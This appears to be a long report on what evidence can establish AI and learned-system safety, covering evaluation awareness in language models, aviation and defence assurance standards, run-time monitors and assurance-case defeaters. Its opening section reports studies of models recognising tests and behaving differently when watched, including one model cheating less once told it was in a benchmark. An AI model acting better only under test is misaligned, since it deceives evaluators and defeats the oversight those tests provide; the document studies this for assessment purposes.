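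Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, at most 3,000 of 30,000 clean results count as evidence, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, clean results set no upper limit, however many there are.

Current models recognise many tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of test and real conversations and asked which were tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese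 models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, but it might not consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues also did not test whether models were hiding their ability by answering dishonestly.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for test awareness that affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

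A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment. The models were also told about the test, so the result may not hold when a model works out for itself that it is being tested.

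Other evidence is mixed on how much thinking about evaluation changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often a model acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in its written reasoning. Knecht and colleagues, whom it also cites, made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. An assessor therefore has to measure the effect for each model rather than apply a standard correction to test results.

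Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it recognises a test, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was "not always verbalized". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method by Hua and colleagues. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Outside assessors can use this method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

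## What evidence aviation requires of autonomous and learned systems

No practical test programme can show that software fails less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation regulators therefore also want process evidence, such as records of code reviews, and they want more of it when a failure could do more harm. This approach works well for software that people write line by line but is poorly suited to neural networks, and regulators in Europe and the United States have not finished the rules that would address this problem.

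### From a hazard to a list of objectives

Before anyone writes software, developers follow an industry guideline called ARP4754B to work out how each aircraft function could fail and how badly the failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. As LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* explains, the severity determines a development assurance level, which the developers pass down to the subsystems that carry out the function. DO-178C lists the objectives for software at each level. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, gives the number of objectives for each level.

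| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"Independence" means that someone who did not produce an item, possibly a colleague, has to verify it, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as a way to comply with its rules. Under its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants should satisfy every objective for their level and produce records showing that they have done so.

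Level C has 36 more objectives than level D but only three more independent checks. Level A adds nine objectives to level C and raises the number of independent checks from 8 to 33, so most of the extra assurance for the most dangerous software comes from having a second person check the work.

The same program can need very different evidence in different uses. If it steers a small uncrewed aircraft slowly along a runway, and the worst outcome is that the aircraft runs onto the grass and bends a wheel, the failure is minor and the developers have 26 objectives to meet. If the program also steers an airliner during take-off, an error could kill passengers, so the developers have 71 objectives to meet.

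### Drones and the SORA method

Many drone operators use a lighter process, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and the chance of hitting another aircraft. These two assessments determine which of six "specific assurance and integrity levels" (SAILs) applies to the operation, and JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) recommends safety objectives for each level.

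The SAILs connect to numerical targets. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets the target at fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and one per billion where air traffic control separates aircraft. An operation with more inherent risk has to show a greater ability to keep control of the drone to meet the same target.

SORA grades each safety measure on integrity, which is how much protection the measure gives, and assurance, which is how the operator demonstrates that protection. EASA describes low assurance as a declaration and medium as a declaration supported by data. High assurance requires validation or proof from a third party, according to DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology*.

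To show that the motor cut-off unit on the refinery's drone works, the operator could declare that it does (low assurance), attach its test report (medium), or have an outside body validate it (high). Better proof does not make the unit safer, so SORA rates a measure by the lower of two grades, one for the safety it provides and one for the proof.

Even at the third of the six levels, the drone's designer still declares that the design complies, using methods EASA has published (*Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III*). Self-declaration saves a lot of work on low-risk flights, but the authority has to trust the declaration or have time to check it.

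### Why tracing and coverage reveal little about a neural network

Much of the evidence for DO-178C comes from requirements tracing and structural coverage. Requirements tracing links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. Reviewers can also trace backwards from the code to find any that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

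TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, shows why neither check is enough. It takes a camera image of the runway and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies a version with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, which are numbers set during training. The code that runs such a network is short and mostly multiplies and adds. One image exercises nearly all of it, so the developers could report almost complete coverage without testing the network on any images of a wet runway.

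No single parameter implements a requirement such as "ignore tyre marks beside the centreline", so a reviewer can trace that requirement only to the network as a whole. The reviewer also cannot identify the parameters that do something nobody asked for.

Both checks still matter for the code around the network, where a programming error is as dangerous as in conventional software. But most of the network's behaviour comes from its training. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The reviewer therefore also needs evidence about the data and the learning process.

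### Learning assurance

EASA calls its replacement learning assurance. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down through requirements and design and up again through testing. EASA and the company Daedalean inserted a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For TaxiNet, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The developers state what the network must do and define its operating domain, for example daylight taxiing on dry or wet runways.
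2. They collect and label images, and show that the labels are correct and that the images represent the whole operating domain. A million pictures of dry runways would not be enough.
3. They train the network and record its design, its settings and the exact data they used.
4. They test the trained network on images that it has not seen. They are looking for generalisation, meaning that it does about as well on new images from the operating domain as on the training images. They also test robustness, for instance whether a smudge on the lens throws the estimate off.
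5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, test it again because the conversion may change its output, and then test the whole taxiing system against the original requirements.

The definition of the operating domain affects every later step. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes it as crucial to the developer's argument because it also guides which data to collect. If the definition omits runways with old, painted-over markings, the training and test images will probably lack them too. The network can then pass every test in step 4 and still follow the wrong line.

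It is also hard to say when the data are complete enough. In MLEAP, a two-year research project managed by EASA, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for practical ways to show that a model generalises and is robust, and that its data are representative. A test on unseen images has the same statistical limits as any other test, however good those methods become.

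Most of this work assumes that the network stops learning before it enters service. A 2024 NASA report on evidence for learned aircraft components focuses on static networks trained in advance on labelled examples.

### Rules and standards still in preparation

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules for aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They are a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Under EASA's framework, assurance evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, control of data and software versions, and monitoring in service. This evidence must also connect to the aircraft's safety assessment. How much evidence a developer needs depends on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the AI.

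EASA classifies AI systems by their relation to the people using them. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with people who oversee them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA's proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. If TaxiNet steered an aircraft with no pilot involved, it would probably be Level 3 and so fall outside the proposal.

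Developers will also need an agreed method for meeting such rules, as DO-178C provides for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, has worked on one since 2019. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027.

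The American regulator, the FAA, has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 31-page document from 2024, sets out principles such as working within existing aviation processes. It gives no dates for AI milestones (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*), whereas EASA, in its roadmap, expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA planned to involve itself directly in AI projects and to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early and discuss a route to certification.

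| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General rules for Level 1 and Level 2 AI | Comments closed in March; EASA had not published its responses by September |
| EASA's second proposal | The same rules adapted to each area of aviation | Due in 2026; still to come in September |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed on 12 August |
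| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development and assurance of machine-learning systems | Draft |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans | Version I, from 2024 |

The September entries come from Ryan (2026), *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The two regulators are also trying to stay aligned, and in June 2026 they announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

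Until these documents are final, developers who want to put a neural network in an aircraft have no settled list of objectives, so they must justify their own choice of evidence, as they would in an assurance case.

### Run-time assurance

A developer can also design the aircraft so that its safety does not depend on the network. In run-time assurance, a simpler, verifiable component monitors the network during operation, and a backup takes over if the network goes wrong. The network can then be opaque, provided that the monitor and the backup are trustworthy.

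Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes such a design for taxiing. Several monitors check the aircraft's position using inertial sensors, GPS and conventional computer vision. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The monitors use traditional algorithms that engineers have verified or could verify. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal reports that in a demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform, the monitors intervened successfully when the network had a simulated defect.

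The developer then has to prove three different things. The monitor must detect every error that could lead to an accident. It must also keep working when the network fails, which is doubtful if the monitor and the network depend on the same camera. The backup must be able to make the aircraft safe in the time available, from any position in which it might have to take over.

The time can be very short. Suppose that an aircraft taxis at 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, and drifts past its permitted offset at an angle that would take it off the runway two seconds later. It has about 26 metres in which to stop, so the brakes must slow it by at least

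12.9² / (2 × 25.7) ≈ 3.2 metres per second, every second.

If the monitor and the switch take half a second to react, only 19 metres remain and the aircraft has to brake a third harder. That may be impossible on a wet runway. The engineers would then have to make the monitor intervene earlier, which would cause more unnecessary stops. A pilot who has watched the network do well for an hour is unlikely to be a better backup in those two seconds. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

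Engineers can also calculate what the monitor needs to check. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that TaxiNet's estimates may be arbitrarily wrong, then derives the conditions they must satisfy for the aircraft to meet two safety requirements.

The method suits taxiing because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop, but stopping on a runway is safe only if no other aircraft is about to land there. An aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep flying it, and such a backup takes much more work to verify than a brake.

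### TaxiNet as a worked case

Asaadi and colleagues, of the NASA contractor KBR, built part of an assurance case for an uncrewed aircraft with TaxiNet on board. They claim that the aircraft's nose wheel stays within two metres of the runway centreline during taxiing. Boeing gave another team a limit of 1.5 metres, so a full case would have to include a justification for the two-metre limit.

An accurate network is not enough to establish the claim, because the aircraft can still stray if the controller that turns the estimates into steering commands performs badly. TaxiNet also gives a single estimate of position without indicating how uncertain it is. Asaadi and colleagues therefore built a second model, covering the whole system, that calculates how likely the aircraft is to be in each of nine bands across the runway's width. It uses the current image, TaxiNet's estimates, the aircraft's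 previous position and a check for images unlike those in the training data. The sum of the probabilities for the seven bands within two metres of the centreline is the confidence that the claim is true at that moment. The model also forecasts the next two seconds, which is roughly how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the limit.

In one simulated scenario, the confidence was about 95%. That figure describes the aircraft's position at one point in one run, so it does not give an evaluator a rate of runway excursions to compare with a target.

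The aircraft also needs a rule for when to act. Asaadi and colleagues treated the claim as false once the model gave at least a 30% chance that the aircraft was outside the limit. They based this threshold on the engineering judgement of their industry partners, who wanted to avoid both excursions and constant stopping. An evaluator would want to see how the number of excursions changes at 20% or 10%.

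They then tested how often TaxiNet and the second model detected that the aircraft was outside the limit, and how often each gave a false alarm when the aircraft was inside it.

| TaxiNet's training conditions | Test conditions | Violations detected, TaxiNet | Violations detected, second model | False alarms, TaxiNet | False alarms, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
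| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The version of TaxiNet trained only in clear weather was almost useless as a warning under cloud, because it nearly always placed the aircraft inside the limit. Step 2 of learning assurance is meant to catch this gap in the data. The second model did far better, but it raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was inside the limit, and it still missed a fifth of the violations in clear weather at 11:45.

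Run-time assurance also calls for a simple, verified monitor, but the second model contains 280 decision trees that learned from images. Those images came from the same collection of simulated environments as TaxiNet's, so a patch of runway that misleads one model could well mislead the other. Asaadi and colleagues left the reliability of the model's software to later work and described their validation as "admittedly not exhaustive". All the tests took place in a flight simulator at constant speed. The researchers also had no access to TaxiNet's training data, so they could not have supplied the evidence about data that EASA wants.

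*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a more aggressive search for failures by a team at Berkeley. The team started the simulated aircraft up to eight metres from the centreline and checked whether it returned to within 1.5 metres of it in ten seconds and stayed there. Without knowing in advance where the training data had gaps, the team found a variety of failures, traced their causes and used synthetic images to retrain the network.

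All of this evidence dates from before the aircraft enters service. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) extend the case to the period in service, using invented figures. They want to prevent the aircraft from running off the side of the runway. One possible cause is that the camera cannot see the centreline markings, and one of the five safeguards disconnects the network when that happens. This safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests before service, so they estimate its reliability at 75%.

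The operators then let the network stay connected for longer, to get more aircraft through the runway. By the original definition, the safeguard fails four times in the next ten taxi runs. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%.

The operators also raise their estimate of how often the markings are obscured. The calculated chance of an excursion rises from 16 to 24 in a million per taxi run, but the rating on the risk matrix stays "low". When the operators also delay the emergency braking, the chance reaches 240 in a million, 15 times the original figure, though there may still have been no accident to alert anyone to the increase.

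Denney and Pai suggest a target of one excursion per million taxi runs. An evaluator should notice that their starting figure for this scenario is already 16, and that they simply assume it meets the target. The figures are better evidence of how quickly the risk grows than of whether it was acceptable at the start. The operators can see that growth only if they keep counting failures by the original definition. If they had redefined a failure when they relaxed the safeguard, some or all of the four failures could have disappeared from the record.

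## What evidence defence requires of autonomous and learned systems

Armed forces use learned systems where an enemy may be trying to make them fail, and often want the systems quickly. Britain requires the contractor to argue that a system is safe and to choose evidence that supports the argument. The American military's main safety standard instead bases the safety tasks required for software on how much control the software has and how much harm it could do.

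Both approaches can be tested on an invented example. An army wants an uncrewed truck to carry supplies along a track between two depots. A neural network looks for people in the truck's camera images, and the truck has to stop for them.

### From fixed processes to a safety case

According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, in January 2005 the Ministry of Defence stopped mandating specific processes in Defence Standard 00-56 (since renumbered 00-056) and began requiring suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases.

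Suppliers gained flexibility but lost detailed instructions. The Ministry declared its software standard, 00-55, obsolete that April and expected 00-56 to provide software guidance instead. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), that guidance proved "elusive" despite several attempts. The obsolete standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded, and the Ministry decided to reissue it.

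Researchers at York worked on the same problem. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, introduced best-practice guidance for software under the 2007 edition of 00-56. York researchers also developed five principles for judging whether a supplier's software evidence is sufficient. As questions about the truck, they are roughly these:

1. Have the developers worked out how the software could contribute to each hazard, and written requirements to prevent it? One might be that the truck stops for a person lying on the track.
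2. Does the intent survive when they turn the requirement into detail? It does not if the people labelling the images mark only upright figures.
3. Does the evidence show that the software meets the requirements?
4. Have the developers looked for hazards that their own design introduces, such as sudden braking in front of another vehicle?
5. Is confidence in the other four answers high enough for the risk that the software creates?

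The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a later edition of 00-056, says that the evidence in a safety case should be objective where practicable and must be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. Track trials and simulations of the truck would be less diverse than they look if the engineers had tuned the simulator to match the trials.

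The contractor must also use engineering methods that can detect counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. For autonomous systems, this includes analysing unexpected behaviour. If the truck leaves the track to avoid a fallen branch, for example, the engineers have to find out whether they designed it to do so or it is a fault.

A contractor can submit a case with gaps in its evidence, but it must explain why the system should operate anyway and how to reduce the remaining risk. Only an accountable person can then judge whether the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

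### What the Ministry adds for AI

Requirements tracing does not work for a neural network, but 00-056 allows contractors to offer an alternative argument. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out much of what that argument must include. Developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together achieve the intent of the original requirement.

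The assurance case therefore depends mostly on the data, which should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean including rare cases, such as people lying on the track, more often than they occur in real life. Accuracy includes using images from the same kind of camera as the truck's. Developers need separate data for training, their own tests and verification by another team.

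The tests must cover the whole operating domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Developers must also show that the system behaves safely outside that domain. If the truck is designed to operate only in daylight, they must show what it does when a delay keeps it out after dusk. They must also consider enemy action, such as someone hanging a painted sheet across the track. After retraining the network, they must test its old behaviour as well as the new. Operators must monitor its performance in service.

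The Ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a neural network, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It sets no scale for how much confidence is enough, but confidence has to match the reliance people place on the system. Where the uncertainty is too great, the Ministry says AI must not be adopted.

A project's ethical risk rating determines who approves it. Minor and moderate risks are handled within the part of the Ministry responsible for the project, major ones need defence-level oversight, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating is based on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A project with poorly tested safeguards could therefore be rated too low and avoid senior scrutiny, so an evaluator should check the evidence for the safeguards before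 relying on the rating.

The directive's covering note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends neural networks that stay fixed after training, and conventional monitors that limit what the whole system can do. An applicant that cannot show compliance because no suitable AI standard exists must still gather evidence from trials, tests and analysis, and keep looking for counter-evidence once the system is in service.

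### A template for a learned sensor with a monitor

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides outline arguments for Dstl, the Ministry's defence laboratory. Each outline comes with defeaters for the author to answer, some of which came from workshops with British, American and German experts.

One template for a learned sensor with a safety monitor has three main sub-claims: the sensor performs adequately, guards detect when the system is about to leave its safe limits, and a recovery action brings it back. A side-claim explains why these three are enough together. The guards monitor the surroundings and the network's state, inputs and outputs. An evaluator applying the template to the truck would look for the following evidence and raise the following doubts.

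| Part of the truck's case | Possible evidence | Doubts to raise |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds people | Real and simulated trials; records of data and training | Does a benchmark score predict failures on this track? |
| The environment guard detects darkness, fog and unfamiliar scenes | Bench tests of a light sensor; trials and simulations for subtler changes | Can it detect every departure from the operating domain? |
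| The health guard detects an unreliable answer | Tests on varied data; proofs, with evidence that their assumptions hold | Has anyone validated the confidence measure? Could an enemy trigger it to halt the truck? |
| The behaviour guard detects values outside set limits | Requirements and tests for each limit | Can an answer be wrong but within the limits? |
| The truck brakes when a guard reports a problem | Design documents and conventional software tests | Is there time to stop? Does needless braking create another danger? |
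| Together, these parts protect people | Modelling and analysis of the whole system | Do the network and guards share an input, or find the same scenes difficult? |

The contractor can answer a doubt with more evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim or a different argument. If the environment guard is unreliable at dusk, for example, the contractor could claim safety only for the middle of the day.

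The guards need different evidence because they detect different problems. One kind of health guard makes small random changes to the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, then counts how often the output stays the same. If the output is still "no person" for 60 of 100 altered images, the confidence is 60%. But the network may produce the same wrong output every time when the scene is unlike anything in its training data, so this method cannot serve as an environment guard.

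An environment guard can instead use a network that has learned to report its own confidence, *c*. During training, engineers replace its prediction *P* with a blend of *P* and the correct answer *T*:

cP + (1 − c)T.

The network can reduce its error by outputting a low confidence value, but low values incur a penalty. The resulting *c* is not a probability, so engineers have to test how low it can fall before the truck should stop, and they must repeat those tests whenever they change the network.

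Bloomfield and colleagues give "identifies 80% of pedestrians" visible for at least a second as a plausible claim for a tracking system of the time. Suppose that the truck's network does equally well, and that the army will accept one undetected person in 10,000 encounters. The guards may then overlook only one in 2,000 of the people whom the network misses:

0.2 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000.

To show this by counting, at 95% confidence, the engineers would need the guards to catch 6,000 people in a row whom the network had missed. The network misses one person in five, so that would take about 30,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole truck directly would take. The monitor saves testing only if the engineers can provoke misses deliberately or verify the guards in another way. This supports the template's choice to keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery software, where conventional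 verification still works.

Adding sensors also helps less when the same thing can defeat all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. But suppose that 2% of people wear camouflage that defeats all five sensors, while each sensor still finds 90% of people overall. The majority vote then misses about 2.5% of people, nearly three times the 0.9% it would miss if the sensors failed independently. The contractor therefore needs evidence about what could make the sensors fail together.

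### American software tasks and weapons reviews

MIL-STD-882E, the American military's 2012 system safety standard, is more specific about software. Developers rate how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has, on a scale from autonomous control with no chance of outside intervention to no effect on safety. These two ratings determine a "level of rigour" from 1 to 5.

At level 1, developers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 omits code analysis, and level 3 also omits design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and level 5 requires no safety-specific work.

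Because the truck could kill someone, its network is at level 1 whether or not an independent guard has time to intervene. If the network only advised a human driver, it would fall to level 3. The level 1 tasks, like civil aviation's software objectives, suit conventional software better than a neural network.

If the developers leave out level 1 tasks, the programme must record a high risk. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. British contractors can also use the American standard, but they must still produce evidence equivalent to what 00-056 requires. The Ministry of Defence's guidance to 00-056 includes an annex on adopting the American standard.

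Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, go through an additional process under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Developers must also show that a weapon attacks only within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off the attack or requests instructions.

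Senior officials review such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need.

### Agents in command and control

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such testing can establish. It collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identifies eight assumptions in them about the system under test.

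An agent is an AI model with additions such as memory, tools and software that lets it work through a task in steps. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent helps plan a campaign. It remembers earlier sessions and delegates questions about supplies, strikes and intelligence to other agents. Such an agent weakens all eight assumptions.

| What testers assume | What the planning agent does |
|---|---|
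| Its possible behaviour is bounded well enough to sample | Devises new actions to reach its goal |
| They can specify its inputs | Chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | Gains tools and databases after approval |
| Its behaviour is repeatable | Builds each step on the last, so small differences grow |
| Test results stay current | Accumulates memories, although nobody has declared a change |
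| Its objective is stable | Changes its priorities as the situation develops |
| Results for each part hold for the whole | Combines answers that are valid separately but conflict |
| A human can supervise it effectively | Delegates and acts quickly, leaving less time to intervene |

The effect on repeatability can be large. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of going as it did in the test, the whole sequence has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of doing so, and a tester who checks one good run has seen only one of many possible runs.

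Richard and colleagues argue that the agent in service is no longer the agent that the testers examined, which weakens the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The test report may still be accurate and the claim well chosen. They conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim about the whole system.

They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Developers could limit the agent to a defined mission, judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer, enforce limits while the agent runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. For the planning agent, the claim "produces sound plans" might become "recommends supply routes in this region from these six databases, and cannot issue orders".

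Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues suggest introducing agents in stages, monitoring them for changed goals and regularly remeasuring their performance. Each approval would expire under set conditions, and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The army might, for instance, set an approval to lapse after 30 days or as soon as anyone connects a new database.

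These conclusions come mostly from comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods rather than from experiments. The paper also leaves human supervision for later research. That is a serious gap for the British approach, because the Ministry bases its AI policy on "meaningful human control".

### Where defence accepts less evidence than civil aviation

The gap is probably small for certified military aircraft, because the Military Aviation Authority directs applicants to EASA's guidance and to the joint standard that civil aviation engineers are preparing. It can be much wider for other equipment.

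Urgency is one reason to accept less evidence. The Ministry of Defence allows its staff to tailor the requirements of 00-056 to a contract, and considers this particularly effective when there is an urgent operational need. In the United States, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that the military must field AI faster than it could in the past. It proposes organising evidence around explicit claims throughout a system's life, which could save time without lowering the standard. Waiting for more evidence can lead to deaths if soldiers have to keep doing the dangerous job themselves. An approval based on urgency should have an end date, because the justification lasts only as long as the emergency.

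Defence can also argue that a system is safe enough by comparing it with a dangerous alternative. Under JSP 936, a team may be able to argue that an AI route planner carries no more risk than the human planner it replaces. The army could argue that using its autonomous truck is safer than sending drivers through an area where convoys are often ambushed. It would then need evidence about the ambushes as well as the truck. The same truck with the same test results might not be safe enough on a training ground at home, where nobody attacks the drivers.

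Secrecy is a weaker reason, because it doesn't reduce the risk and mainly limits who can check the evidence. Under 00-056, a contractor that cannot show an independent auditor everything, for example because of foreign export controls, must tell the Ministry as early as possible. The public cannot see the risk assessment toolkit that accompanies JSP 936, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military AI ethics tool. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps they found, but nobody outside those programmes can confirm it.

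## How reviewers find and weigh doubts about an argument

Reviewers who can see all the evidence still have to work out what is wrong with it. The people who write an assurance case give reasons to believe its top-level claim, and they usually hope to get the system into service. Reviewers therefore have to supply many of the reasons for doubt, decide which ones matter, and judge how much confidence remains.

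### Three kinds of defeater

A vague worry becomes a defeater once it is specific enough to investigate. The refinery's engineers would find it hard to investigate a worry that the brakes may be unreliable, but they could run a trial to check a worry that the drone may need more than five metres to stop in a tailwind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, trace two kinds of defeater, rebutting and undercutting, to the philosopher John Pollock. Software engineers later added a third kind, undermining defeaters.

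| Kind | What it challenges | Example from the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | In a strong tailwind, the drone needs eight metres to stop |
| Undercutting | An inference | The flight computer could keep running but steer wrongly, which neither branch of the argument covers |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The engineers ran every braking trial on a calm day |

Each kind of doubt calls for a different response. If the drone needs eight metres to stop, the claim that it stops within five is false. In the worst case it would end up a metre beyond the fence, so the engineers have to improve the brakes or move the software boundary. Because of the steering fault, the top-level claim no longer follows, so the argument needs another branch. The calm-day trials leave open whether the drone brakes well in wind, so the engineers need better trials to find out.

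### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation makes the search for defeaters the main work of an assurance case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it from Francis Bacon's idea, published in 1620, that one can establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Diemert explains in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026) that anyone who lacks confidence in a claim must have a reason to doubt it, so confidence should grow as engineers eliminate those reasons. They add the defeaters to the diagram, answer each with further argument or evidence, and mark any they cannot fully answer as residual doubts.

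In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) advise reviewers to try to show that an argument is insufficient. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The official review of the Nimrod crash, for example, found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Trying to show that an argument is insufficient can create the opposite bias, so Ayoub and colleagues also ask reviewers to score the evidence for both sufficiency and insufficiency. A reviewer might give a test report 0.5 for sufficiency and 0.2 for insufficiency, leaving 0.3 undecided.

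Suppose the refinery's reviewers start with the three defeaters in the table and add a fourth, that the steel tanks may block the satellite signal. The engineers run 40 braking trials near the wind limit, and the longest stop is 4.6 metres. A reviewer challenges this evidence by asking whether the drone was carrying its camera. It was, so the reviewers mark the tailwind and calm-day defeaters as eliminated.

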